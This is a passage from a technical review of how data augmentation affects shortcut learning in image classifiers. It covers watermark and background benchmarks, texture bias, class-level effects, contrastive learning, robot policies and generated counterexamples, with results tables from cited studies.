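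The carton column avoids this problem, and its figures are less encouraging. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each carton image counts for two points. Mixup's improvement from 40 to 38 is therefore a single image, and even the CutMix network recognised 11 more cartons with the watermark than without it. The last column, the average probability of "carton" across all classes, fell much further, so the augmentations probably weakened the shortcut on images of other objects. The two measures can diverge widely, as they did for a vision transformer (ViT-B/32, a different type of image network) that lost only 8.7 points overall but still gained 34 on cartons.

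The gains seem to depend on using the augmentation while the network learns its features. When Li and colleagues froze a standard network's features and refitted only its last layer with each augmentation, the watermark lowered accuracy by 23.4 to 25.8 points, compared with 25.4 without augmentation. Reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet rose slightly, with the BG-Gap increasing from 5.2 points to between 5.4 and 5.9.

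UrbanCars is a harder test because it deliberately includes two shortcuts. The table shows how many points accuracy drops from its in-distribution level when one or both cues are unusual.

| Training | Both unusual | Unusual object | Unusual background | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.2 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 61.8 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 98.3% |
| Cutout | 71.4 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 97.8% |
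| AugMix | 70.2 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2% |
| CutMix | 86.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 96.6% |

CutMix, the best of the four against the watermark, roughly tripled the background gap and more than halved the object gap. Models trained with it were about 10% accurate on images where both cues were unusual, compared with 50% for random guessing. Li and colleagues compare this pattern to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, because reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. They also count Cutout and AugMix as examples, but those two increases are less than a percentage point and may not mean much.

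The way CutMix assigns labels probably explains much of this. Suppose it pastes a patch from a photograph of a truck over 30% of a photograph of a sedan, and the patch shows only forest road. The new label is 70% urban and 30% country, and the road is the only evidence for the 30%. A network that has learned to recognise roads will fit this image better than one that uses only the cars. Background takes up much more of an UrbanCars image than the fireplug or cow does, so patches that contain only background should be common.

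### Spider webs

Benchmarks like these can only reveal shortcuts that their designers had in mind. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to compare two training procedures without first guessing how they differ. It is based on the idea that networks that use different features also depend on different training images. For instance, a network that recognises spiders by their webs should get more help from training photographs that show webs.

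To measure this dependence, ModelDiff trains many networks on random subsets of the training data and records how well each one classifies a given test image x. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the result from the training images in the subset:

f(x, S′) ≈ Σᵢ θᵢ · 1[training image i is in S′]

Here f is the network's loss or its margin on x after training on the subset S′. The list of coefficients θ, called a datamodel, estimates how much each training image affects the result on x. ModelDiff computes one datamodel per test image for each training procedure and scales each datamodel to length 1.

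ModelDiff next removes what the two procedures have in common. For each test image, it projects the first procedure's datamodel onto the second's and subtracts that projection from the first. Suppose there are only two training images, a spider on bare ground and a spider in a web, and the datamodels for some test image are (0.8, 0.6) with augmentation and (1, 0) without. The projection is (0.8, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.6), because only the augmented networks' predictions depended on the photograph with the web.

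ModelDiff then applies principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, to these remainders across all test images. Each direction u is a weighted combination of training images. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the tables of datamodels for the two procedures, a large value of

‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²

means that u matters much more to the first procedure than to the second. A person inspects the test images that align best with u, guesses what they have in common, and adds that feature to other images to see whether the two sets of networks respond differently. This last step is what makes the evidence strong. The regression only suggests a candidate, while the edit measures reliance directly.

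Shah and colleagues used the method on ResNet-18 networks trained on Living17, a set of animal classes taken from ImageNet. Training with flips and random crops raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. One of the groups ModelDiff found consisted of spiders in webs. Overlaying a web on random images raised average confidence in "spider" by 15 percentage points in networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point in those trained without it. (At 30% opacity, the increases were 11 points and 1 point.) Another group consisted of salamanders with yellow and black spots. Overlaying yellow dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 without. Both differences grew as the overlay became stronger.

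Flips cannot remove a spider from a picture, so cropping is the likelier cause. For example, a web might fill a photograph, with a small spider a quarter of the way in from the left and a quarter of the way down. A randomly placed crop with half the photograph's width and height would include the spider only one time in four, but it would always include some of the web. The other three in four crops would still be labelled "spider" in training, although they don't show one, so the network could only use the web to predict the label. About 18% of crops cover less than a quarter of the image under the standard setting, which picks the crop's area uniformly between 8% and 100% of the whole.

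The case study does not establish that augmented networks rely on more shortcuts overall. ModelDiff also found directions that mattered mainly to the networks without augmentation, but the augmented networks relied more on both of the features that Shah and colleagues tested with edits. Confidence is an imperfect measure, because the same change in a network's scores affects it less when those scores are already extreme. Still, that alone can hardly explain a gap of 15 points to 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an eight-point improvement, not the greater reliance on these two features.

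Pretraining produced a similar trade-off in another of their case studies, which used the Waterbirds dataset. Networks pretrained on ImageNet no longer associated a yellow patch with landbirds, but adding human faces to the background slightly increased their confidence in "landbird".

### Outlines and textures

Cropping can favour texture over shape for the same reason. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on 1,200 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. They defined shape bias as

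images classified by shape / (images classified by shape + images classified by texture)

Fur is good evidence of a cat, so texture is not always a shortcut. It becomes one if people use the network on sketches, toys or statues.

Hermann and colleagues suspected that random crops make shape less reliable, because each crop shows a different part of an object's outline but usually keeps its texture. They trained four kinds of network on ImageNet with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the centre. Shape bias was lower with random crops in all four. For ResNet-50, it was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with centre crops. Its accuracy was higher with random crops, at 76.6% compared with 70.7%.

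The preference for texture does not seem to be built into these networks. In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. So the training data, including the augmentations, probably explains much of the texture bias.

Edits that change an image's appearance had the opposite effect to random crops. Hermann and colleagues applied each edit to half of the training images, on top of random crops. Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Cutout raised it only to 21.4%, which makes sense because covering a square leaves the surrounding texture intact. Colour distortion did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, while noise and blur each lowered it by about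 a percentage point.

The effects added up. Colour distortion, blur and noise together brought shape bias to 36.1%, and also limiting crops to at least 64% of the image brought it to 48.7%. With stronger edits and longer training, it reached 62.2%. The share of images classified by shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the ratio didn't rise merely because the network got worse at recognising textures. Accuracy on human-drawn sketches of ImageNet classes went from 22.4% to 30.5%.

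ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1% over these changes, mostly after the limit on crops. Anyone who chooses augmentations by accuracy on ordinary validation images would therefore keep the aggressive crops and the stronger texture bias that comes with them.

### Classes that lose

Augmentation can also harm individual classes while raising average accuracy. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that strong random crops had this effect on ImageNet, lowering accuracy on some classes by as much as 20%. When they applied crops only to the classes that benefited, accuracy on the other classes still fell.

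*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains why that remedy failed. A small crop of a car photograph may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car" in training, so the network then predicts "car" for photographs from the "wheel" class. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not help, because the misleading examples come from the car photographs. Weakening the crops for classes that the network wrongly predicts, like "car", raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

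Some of the reported harm is an artefact of ImageNet's labels, which allow only one answer per image even when several are right. By the original labels, stronger crops cost 83 classes more than four percentage points of accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any correct label, only 37 classes lost that much, and none lost more than 11 points. In an extreme case, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% by the original labels, but with the corrected labels the strongest crops gave the best result.

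A drop in one class's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the network has learned a shortcut, since a wheel really is part of a car. But as with the spider webs, the drop happens because the crop removes the part of the image that would justify the label, and the network is still trained on that label.

Mixup and CutMix also affect classes unevenly. In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and averaged the results over five runs. Average accuracy rose by about 0.9 points with Mixup and 1.6 with CutMix, but it fell in 332 of the 1,000 classes with Mixup and in 225 with CutMix.

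Those counts overstate the harm because they include every class with any decline. If Mixup had no effect, about half of the classes would decline by chance, and the average decline here was only about two points, or one validation image. Larger changes are more convincing, such as those in a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, where Mixup lowered accuracy on dolphins by 6.7 points and raised it on beetles by 7.3. Lee and colleagues also found that leaving a random 10% of the ImageNet training images unmixed reduced the number of declining classes to 316 and 187 and slightly improved average accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents another method, which aims to limit how much augmentation widens the spread of accuracy between classes, with encouraging results on five datasets.

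Evidence about uneven accuracy within a class is weaker. Chiu, Chen and Ma (2023), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, sorted the 20,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into eight groups by background colour. They measured how much a network's accuracy varied across background colours within each class, and took high variation as a sign that the network relied on background colour. On CIFAR-10, the spread was 2.24 points with standard training, 2.17 with Mixup and 1.91 with Cutout or CutMix. On CIFAR-100, it was 12.24 with standard training, 11.94 with Mixup, 12.45 with Cutout and 12.62 with CutMix. They conclude that these augmentations do not solve the problem.

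However, accuracy varies by chance between small groups of images, even if colour has no effect. For a class with n test images and accuracy p, Chiu and colleagues' formula would give a spread of about √(7p(1 − p)/(n − 1)) from chance alone. That is about 1.8 points for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per class and 95% accuracy, and about 11 points for CIFAR-100, with 100 images per class and 78.5% accuracy. Most of the spread they measured could be noise, so their figures are weak evidence on whether Mixup or CutMix changes reliance on background colour.

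### When augmentations take the place of labels

In contrastive learning, augmentations matter even more, because a network learns from them instead of from labels. SimCLR, a well-known method of this kind, makes two edited copies, or views, of each image. It trains the network to give the two views similar features and to give views of different images different ones. For a pair of views x₁ and x₂, the loss is

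−log [ exp(s(x₁, x₂)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x₁, x′)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity between the network's features for two views, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the other views in the batch.

A cue lowers this loss if it is the same in both views but differs between images. If SimCLR used only crops, the network could match two views of a lake by their shade of blue. Separate colour jitter on each view makes that shade unreliable, so the network has to use another cue, which might be the bird or the ripples on the water. If one crop contains the bird and the other only water, they share only the water. The choice of augmentations therefore determines which cues the network can ignore, including ones that a later task may need. For example, strong colour jitter makes the network less likely to learn colour features, which could be core evidence for distinguishing two similar species.

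Few recent studies have tested these effects. In one, *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered the top left ninth of each image with a different random patch. The patch identified the image but was unrelated to its class. They trained small networks with SimCLR, then fitted a linear classifier to the learned features. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy was about 70% without the patches and 10%, which is chance level, with them. Accuracy also fell to chance on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. Once the networks could match views by their patches, the loss was close to zero, so learning other features could reduce it very little.

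Wang and colleagues also tested a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. A random patch in the corner does little to help reconstruct the rest of the picture, and accuracy changed by less than a point on all three datasets. But on clean STL-10 images, the masked autoencoder was about 15 points less accurate than SimCLR. The two methods also used different network types, and neither network was close in size to the vision models companies now deploy.

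Larger networks from 2023 and before show a milder version of the problem with a real shortcut. Li and colleagues tested MoCo v3, another contrastive method, on ImageNet-W. With a ResNet-50, the watermark lowered accuracy by 20.7 points, less than after standard training, but it raised accuracy on cartons by 44 points instead of 40. With a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the watermark lowered accuracy by 16.0 points after MoCo v3 and 6.7 after standard training, and the BG-Gap was also wider after MoCo v3, at 7.8 points against 5.4. A masked autoencoder of the same size lost 4.6 points to the watermark and had a BG-Gap of 4.5. Part of the difference between the masked autoencoder and MoCo v3 may come from the last stage of training, which adjusted all of the masked autoencoder's weights to ImageNet's labels but fitted only a final classifier for MoCo v3.

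## How far does augmentation aimed at a known shortcut remove it?

Targeted augmentation can remove most, but rarely all, of a network's reliance on the targeted shortcut. It works best when the edits leave the shortcut uncorrelated with the label across the whole training set. Hiding or blurring the shortcut is much less effective, and a network can start relying on the shortcut again after a single training pass through unedited data.

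### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to stop networks from relying on texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the colours and brushwork of another, to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted cat keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur, and the new texture is unrelated to the label.

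To check the repainting, they also trained networks that see an image only as separate patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape. On ordinary photographs, such a network had the correct label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. On repainted ones, the figure was only 10%, so the repainting had removed most of the usable texture.

A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training and 96% for human volunteers. It therefore still chose the texture in about one case in five. The test images came from a different style-transfer algorithm than the training images, so the network could not have succeeded merely by getting used to one algorithm's output.

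Training only on repainted images lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on repainted and ordinary images together brought it back to 74.6%, and further training on ordinary images alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network. But the 81% shape bias is for the network trained only on repainted images. Texture still predicts the label in half of the mixed training set, and in all of the images used in the final stage. We therefore can't assume that the most accurate network kept the preference for shape.

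*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) repeated the approach on four datasets and added domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal which set of images an example came from. Shape bias and robustness increased, but accuracy did not. Style transfer seems to shift the network further towards shape than the strongest mix of generic edits that Hermann and colleagues tried, but it reduces accuracy more.

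### New backgrounds

Background replacement is among the augmentations that have removed a shortcut most completely. *Noise or Signal* trained a network on images in which each object had a background from a randomly chosen class. On test images with random backgrounds, this network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs. It was 22.3 points more accurate on images with misleading backgrounds, where all objects of one class were pasted onto scenery from the next class on the list.

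Part of these gains could come from practice with pasted images, since the test images were made with the same tool. Two other results are harder to explain that way. First, the network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that all showed the object. The BG-Gap compares accuracy on two of those sets, so it was also at most 3.8 points, compared with at least 12.6 for networks trained on the benchmark's unedited photographs. Second, when shown only the background, the network classified just 15% of images correctly, slightly above chance and about a third of the figure for networks with ordinary training.

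As the linear model predicts, the network did worse on the original photographs, where the background is a helpful cue. The conditions also favoured augmentation, because the editors had an outline of every object and edited every training image.

### Removing the bird instead of the lake

An edit can also keep the shortcut and remove the core feature. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, compared the two approaches and combined them. They kept every original photograph in the training set. In one kind of added copy, the bird stays, the background becomes random noise or shuffled pixels, and the label does not change. In the other, the background stays, something else fills the place where the bird was, and the label becomes "not waterbird". The loss for this second kind is

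−log(1 − P(waterbird | copy))

For an image of an empty lake, the loss is 2.3 if the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1.

The table shows their results on Waterbirds, where "usual" means waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and "swapped" means the reverse.

| Copies added to the training set | Usual backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds | Gap (points) |
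|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 76.1% | 22.3 |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% | 17.7 |
| Bird replaced with noise | 98.1% | 73.2% | 24.9 |
| Bird replaced with realistic scenery | 95.2% | 85.6% | 9.6 |
| Noise backgrounds and realistic bird removal | 94.8% | 89.6% | 5.2 |

The label counts explain much of this pattern. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water. With only two classes, labelling a copy with the bird removed "not waterbird" amounts to labelling it "landbird", so removing the birds adds 1,057 water scenes that count as "landbird" and 184 that count as "waterbird". Water now appears 1,241 times with each label, and a network that looks only at the background can do no better than guess. Replacing the background with noise teaches the network to recognise birds without water, but images that do show water are still labelled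 "waterbird" as often as before.

Bird removal fails if the edit is easy to spot. When noise fills the hole, the network can learn that noise means "not waterbird" and continue to use the lake in all other images, which is probably why accuracy on swapped backgrounds fell below that of standard training. The realistic scenery came from a generative model that fills in missing parts of images, and Chang and colleagues conclude that bird removal works best when the filling looks natural. On ImageNet-9, the nine-class benchmark from *Noise or Signal*, they cut out a whole rectangle because an object-shaped hole would still reveal the class.

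Chang and colleagues' ImageNet-9 results also show that an edit can raise accuracy without reducing reliance by much. Adding copies with shuffled backgrounds raised accuracy on all four test sets. It rose from 82.0% to 83.5% on ordinary photographs and from 47.5% to 53.3% on misleading backgrounds, but the BG-Gap shrank only from 19.5 to 16.7 points. They suggest that the extra copies also gave the network more training in recognising the objects. When they measured how much a misleading background raised the probability of its own class, realistic object removal reduced reliance more than shuffled backgrounds did, although it gave lower accuracy on misleading backgrounds, at 50.0%.

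### Camera traps and skin lesions

The evidence that augmentation removes shortcuts is much weaker for those that nobody inserted on purpose. Chang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise 15 classes of animals in photographs from camera traps, which are automatic cameras that biologists leave in the wild, and tested them at locations that were not in the training data. The standard network had an AUC of 70.2 (random guessing gives 50). Nine edits, each used alone, gave between 68.9 and 71.9, and most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The best combination of edits, without any other remedy, reached 72.3.

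One possible reason is that a camera trap's background is only partly a shortcut. A rock or a fence post identifies one location, but desert scrub is evidence about which species might walk past, even at a new desert location. Replacing the whole background discards both. A better edit would randomise only the features that vary between locations and are unrelated to the species, for instance by pasting each animal into scenes from other cameras in the same habitat. Alternatively, the network may have done badly at new locations because of lighting or distance, in which case no background edit would help much.

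Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways to correct a network after a person marks the irrelevant part of an image. One of them, augmentation, adds copies of the image with the marked region changed. It worked well on two artificial datasets with a telltale square in the corner of each image. On handwritten digits, it raised accuracy on test images without the shortcut from 78.9% to 98.9%, matching a network that never saw the squares. On pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 87.7%, against 89.1% without the squares. But when the marks covered only part of the square, the gains shrank from 20 to 6.7 points for digits and from 29.4 to 3.4 for clothing, because the edited copies still contained the rest of the square.

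Friedrich and colleagues also tested ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches correlate with the diagnosis. Augmentation left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 87.5% compared with 88.4% without it, and none of the other five methods improved it either. This result is hard to interpret because the network may not have relied much on the patches, the edits may have failed, or the network may have switched to another cue. They noticed that dark corners in some of the photographs might be another shortcut.

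A more direct test would be to measure the flip rate after pasting a patch onto photographs that have none. The same edit can be used as augmentation, and it can also be made with rulers or black frames, but the existing imbalance has to be taken into account. If 40% of benign lesions have a patch and no malignant ones do, pasting patches onto a random 40% of all photographs would leave them on 64% of benign and 40% of malignant lesions, so a patch would still be evidence that a lesion is benign. Pasting them onto 40% of the malignant photographs only would make the two rates equal.

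### A blurred shortcut is still a shortcut

Decorrelating a cue means making it independent of the label, while degrading it means making it harder to see. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, compared the two directly. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph, with one texture assigned to each of the ten classes, and varied the probability p that the texture matched the object. The information that the texture carries about the label, in bits, is

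I = log₂ 10 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/9)

This is zero when p = 0.1, because the texture then matches the label only by chance, and 3.32 bits when p = 1. Blurring the textures does not change either value as long as the network can still tell all ten apart.

Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the frozen features of seven image representations and averaged the results. In the conflict images, the texture belonged to a different class from the object.

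| Texture in training | Information (bits) | Accuracy on images like the training data | Accuracy on conflict images | Conflict images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches 10% of the time | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| Matches 50% | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| Matches 75% | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| Always matches | 3.32 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| Always matches, images degraded | up to 3.32 | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

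Degrading the images did almost nothing to stop the classifiers from using texture, and accuracy on conflict images was even lower than with clear images. Letting the texture disagree with the label a quarter of the time cut texture-based answers from 85.5% to 29.3%. This difference would not show up on an ordinary test set. With one vision transformer's features, accuracy on images like the training data was 89.1% in the degraded condition and 89.4% in the 50% condition, but accuracy on conflict images was 3.7% and 72.5%.

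This seems to contradict the experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which moving a line by up to two pixels helped the network even when the line still predicted the label perfectly. But they moved only the line, not the cats and dogs, whereas degrading a whole image also removes detail from the object, so the shortcut may not become any harder to learn relative to the core feature. Their test images also had no line, so the two cues never conflicted. Making a shortcut harder to see can help if the edit spares the core feature, but breaking the shortcut's correlation with the label is more dependable.

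### Counterexamples that come late

Developers often discover a shortcut only after training. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small number of edited images could still correct the network. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then continued training with a 4 × 4-pixel patch in the lower right corner of every car image. They measured reliance by adding the patch to 9,000 test images of other objects. The patch changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% for a copy saved before training with the patch began.

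About half of the tiny correction set was images of objects other than cars, with the patch added and their true labels kept, such as a frog labelled "frog". The rest was images of cars without the patch. The network trained on this set for five epochs, or passes through the data, with 5,000 ordinary replayed images in each. A matched control used the same images and labels but left the patch off the non-car images. Any difference between the two must therefore come from breaking the link between patch and label, not from extra training or extra pictures of cars.

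| Images in the correction set | Predictions changed by the patch, after counterexamples | After the matched control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% |

Continued training alone reduced reliance somewhat, but adding more control images did not reduce it further. The counterexamples reduced it much more, and with 50 images they did better in all five independently trained networks. Accuracy on cars also rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, though the cars without a patch may account for some of that increase.

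So augmentation can reduce reliance on a shortcut even when it starts late and uses few images, but some reliance remains. After 50 images, the patch still changed about eight times as many predictions as in the network that had never learned it, and after 200 images about five times as many. Zhang and colleagues' setting was also easy, because the network had learned to recognise cars before the patch appeared in its training data and the experimenters knew exactly what to edit. A network that has used a shortcut from the start may have weaker core features. Friedrich and colleagues tested that case by adding their edited copies after 50 epochs of training on images of digits and clothing with squares. Test accuracy recovered there too, although accuracy alone doesn't measure how much reliance remained.

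The reverse order is riskier. Park and colleagues trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 images whose textures matched the label only by chance, then continued on images where texture was a strong cue. The networks classified 6.8% of conflict images by texture before the second stage, 82.7% after one epoch of it, and 100% after 48 epochs. They recognised objects poorly before the second stage, with 30.5% accuracy on conflict images, so a stronger network might shift to texture more slowly. Anyone who fine-tunes an augmented network on unedited data should measure its reliance on the shortcut again afterwards. Geirhos and colleagues used this kind of fine-tuning as the final stage in training their most accurate network.

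### Robots that go by the camera angle

Shortcuts also affect robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers train them on combined datasets from different laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. A policy can therefore use the viewpoint or background to infer which dataset a scene resembles and which task is likely. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the training data.

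Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly such a collection ties irrelevant factors to the task. For two datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect match, is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of viewpoint and task within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, in every combination, C is 8 and the result falls to 0.33. The combinations are essential. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in a simulation from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on new pairings of viewpoint and task dropped to zero.

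Xing and colleagues then tried to repair existing data by editing it. In one experiment, they swapped objects between scenes so that neither the background nor the viewpoint indicated which object the robot should handle. The policies relied less on the shortcut in simulation and on a real robot arm, but the researchers did not assess whether the robots completed more tasks.

The other experiment used a real arm and π0, a policy already pretrained on large robot datasets. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on one task filmed from one camera and a second task filmed from another, then tested it with the cameras swapped. Human raters scored how far the robot performed the task paired with the camera in training instead of the one it was instructed to do, with 0 meaning it never did.

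| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus each image redrawn from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| Original recordings plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |

The views redrawn by an image-generating model broke the link between camera and task and removed three-quarters of the shortcut behaviour. The new recordings did even better, although they left that link intact for the two original objects. But they also gave the policy more real demonstrations, so some of their advantage in success rate may be unrelated to the shortcut.

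## Can generated edits supply the missing examples?

Image-generating models can supply some of the examples that a training set lacks, such as waterbirds in forests, but in direct comparisons they have helped much less than exact edits. An exact edit needs an outline of the object or a separate layer for each part of the scene, and few datasets come with either. A generative model needs only the photograph and an instruction, but its edit may not match the instruction or may change the bird along with the background, so someone has to check the output.

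### From a suspected shortcut to a new training image

The usual pipeline proposes a shortcut, edits images to change it, filters out failed edits and retrains the network on the rest. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version, ALIA, in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-based Augmentation*. According to *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), ALIA first runs a captioning model on a set of photographs. The language model GPT-4 then condenses the captions into a list of settings that do not mention the class. For bird photographs, the list might include "a bamboo forest".

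Next, an image generator redraws the training photographs to match these settings. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. A common way to edit a photograph is to add noise to it and have the model remove the noise using a new description. Adding a little noise preserves most of the photograph, possibly including the lake, while adding enough for the model to replace the lake may also cause it to change the bird.

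ALIA then applies two filters. One uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to remove obvious failures. The other removes subtler failures by discarding any edit that a classifier trained on the original photographs labels with high confidence. This second filter could backfire when the classifier relies on a shortcut. If it relies on backgrounds, for example, it might confidently label a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, and the filter would discard the kind of image that the training set lacks.

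On Waterbirds, ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy by 7% over other augmentations, according to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), though adding real photographs gave better overall accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues later announced that they were rerunning their experiments because of a bug in how their code saved networks. In the new runs, traditional augmentation outperformed ALIA at telling bird species apart, and images generated from text alone outperformed it on aircraft with a ResNet-50. The Waterbirds figure therefore also needs some caution.

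ALIA also chooses its edits without using the network's errors, and it can't revise its descriptions based on the images they produce. *Controlled Training Data Generation* criticises both limitations.

### Letting the network's behaviour choose the edit

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for networks that get the right answer from the wrong evidence. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained network's own predictions to find such evidence.

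The method uses a diffusion model to search for a small, realistic edit that flips the network's prediction. In the earlier example of smiling faces with a copyright watermark, such an edit might make the network call a serious face "smiling". A teacher, who can be a person, then compares the two images. If the mouth has changed, the network was right to change its prediction. If only the watermark has changed, the edited image is a counterexample and goes into the training set with the label "serious". The network trains on the enlarged set, and the process repeats. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, because the search finds changes that affect the network's predictions.

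The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups of each dataset. In the first four tasks, the networks trained on 1,000 images in which the shortcut correlated strongly with the label.

| Task | Shortcut | Standard training | Random diffusion edits | Last-layer retraining | Bender and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 54.9% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
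| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

Random edits with a diffusion model made no difference in three of the five tasks, so generating more images is not enough. The follicle result is notable because the shortcut is the object's own size, which changing the background could not fix. The method also worked when the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut, where last-layer retraining has no examples to rebalance. The tissue slides were the only task on which another method did better (81.3%), by penalising the network for responding to the shortcut.

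But in most of these experiments, the teacher was a second network that Bender and colleagues trained on additional data without the correlation. A developer with such a network would have little need to repair the first one. A human teacher also improved accuracy, but Bender and colleagues report this only for the squares, the simplest of the five tasks. When they used a teacher that answered at random, accuracy on the squares fell to chance, so adding wrongly labeled images can be worse than adding none.

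The results also depend heavily on the image generator. With three other generators, accuracy on the tissue slides was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than with standard training.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution to decide where to edit images. Its method divides an image into regions and searches for a small set whose removal shifts the network from the correct class, such as "goose", towards a similar one, such as "coot". It fills these regions with blurred and averaged content from the same image, so it needs no generative model. If the network still predicts "goose", but by a smaller margin, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label, to encourage the network to use the remaining evidence.

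With a frozen CLIP image encoder and a new final classifier, this raised accuracy from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Most of the gain came from how the method fills the regions, since choosing regions the same way without the special filling gave only 34.8% on ImageNet-R. For a fully trained ResNet-101, accuracy stayed at about 79% on ImageNet and rose by less than two points on ImageNet-R. Training took about 1.5 times as long as usual.

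Better accuracy on paintings is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. The method's safeguard is also weak because it uses the network itself to check whether enough evidence remains in the image. A network that relies on the lake could therefore accept an image from which the search has removed the mallard, and that image would have the same effect as a crop that shows only water.

### Edits that fail and edits that do damage

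An edit can leave the shortcut in place. Such an image does little harm because its label is still correct, but it also does little to break the correlation. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of images, and editing switches it between land and water in 20% of them, regardless of the label. The background then matches the label in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of images. The background is still a useful cue, and removing the correlation would require switching it in half the images.

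An edit can also produce a false accept, such as a woodpecker painted where the mallard was and still labelled "waterbird". Every false accept makes the bird's shape a less reliable predictor of the label, so the network becomes more likely to rely on any shortcut that the edits do not randomise.

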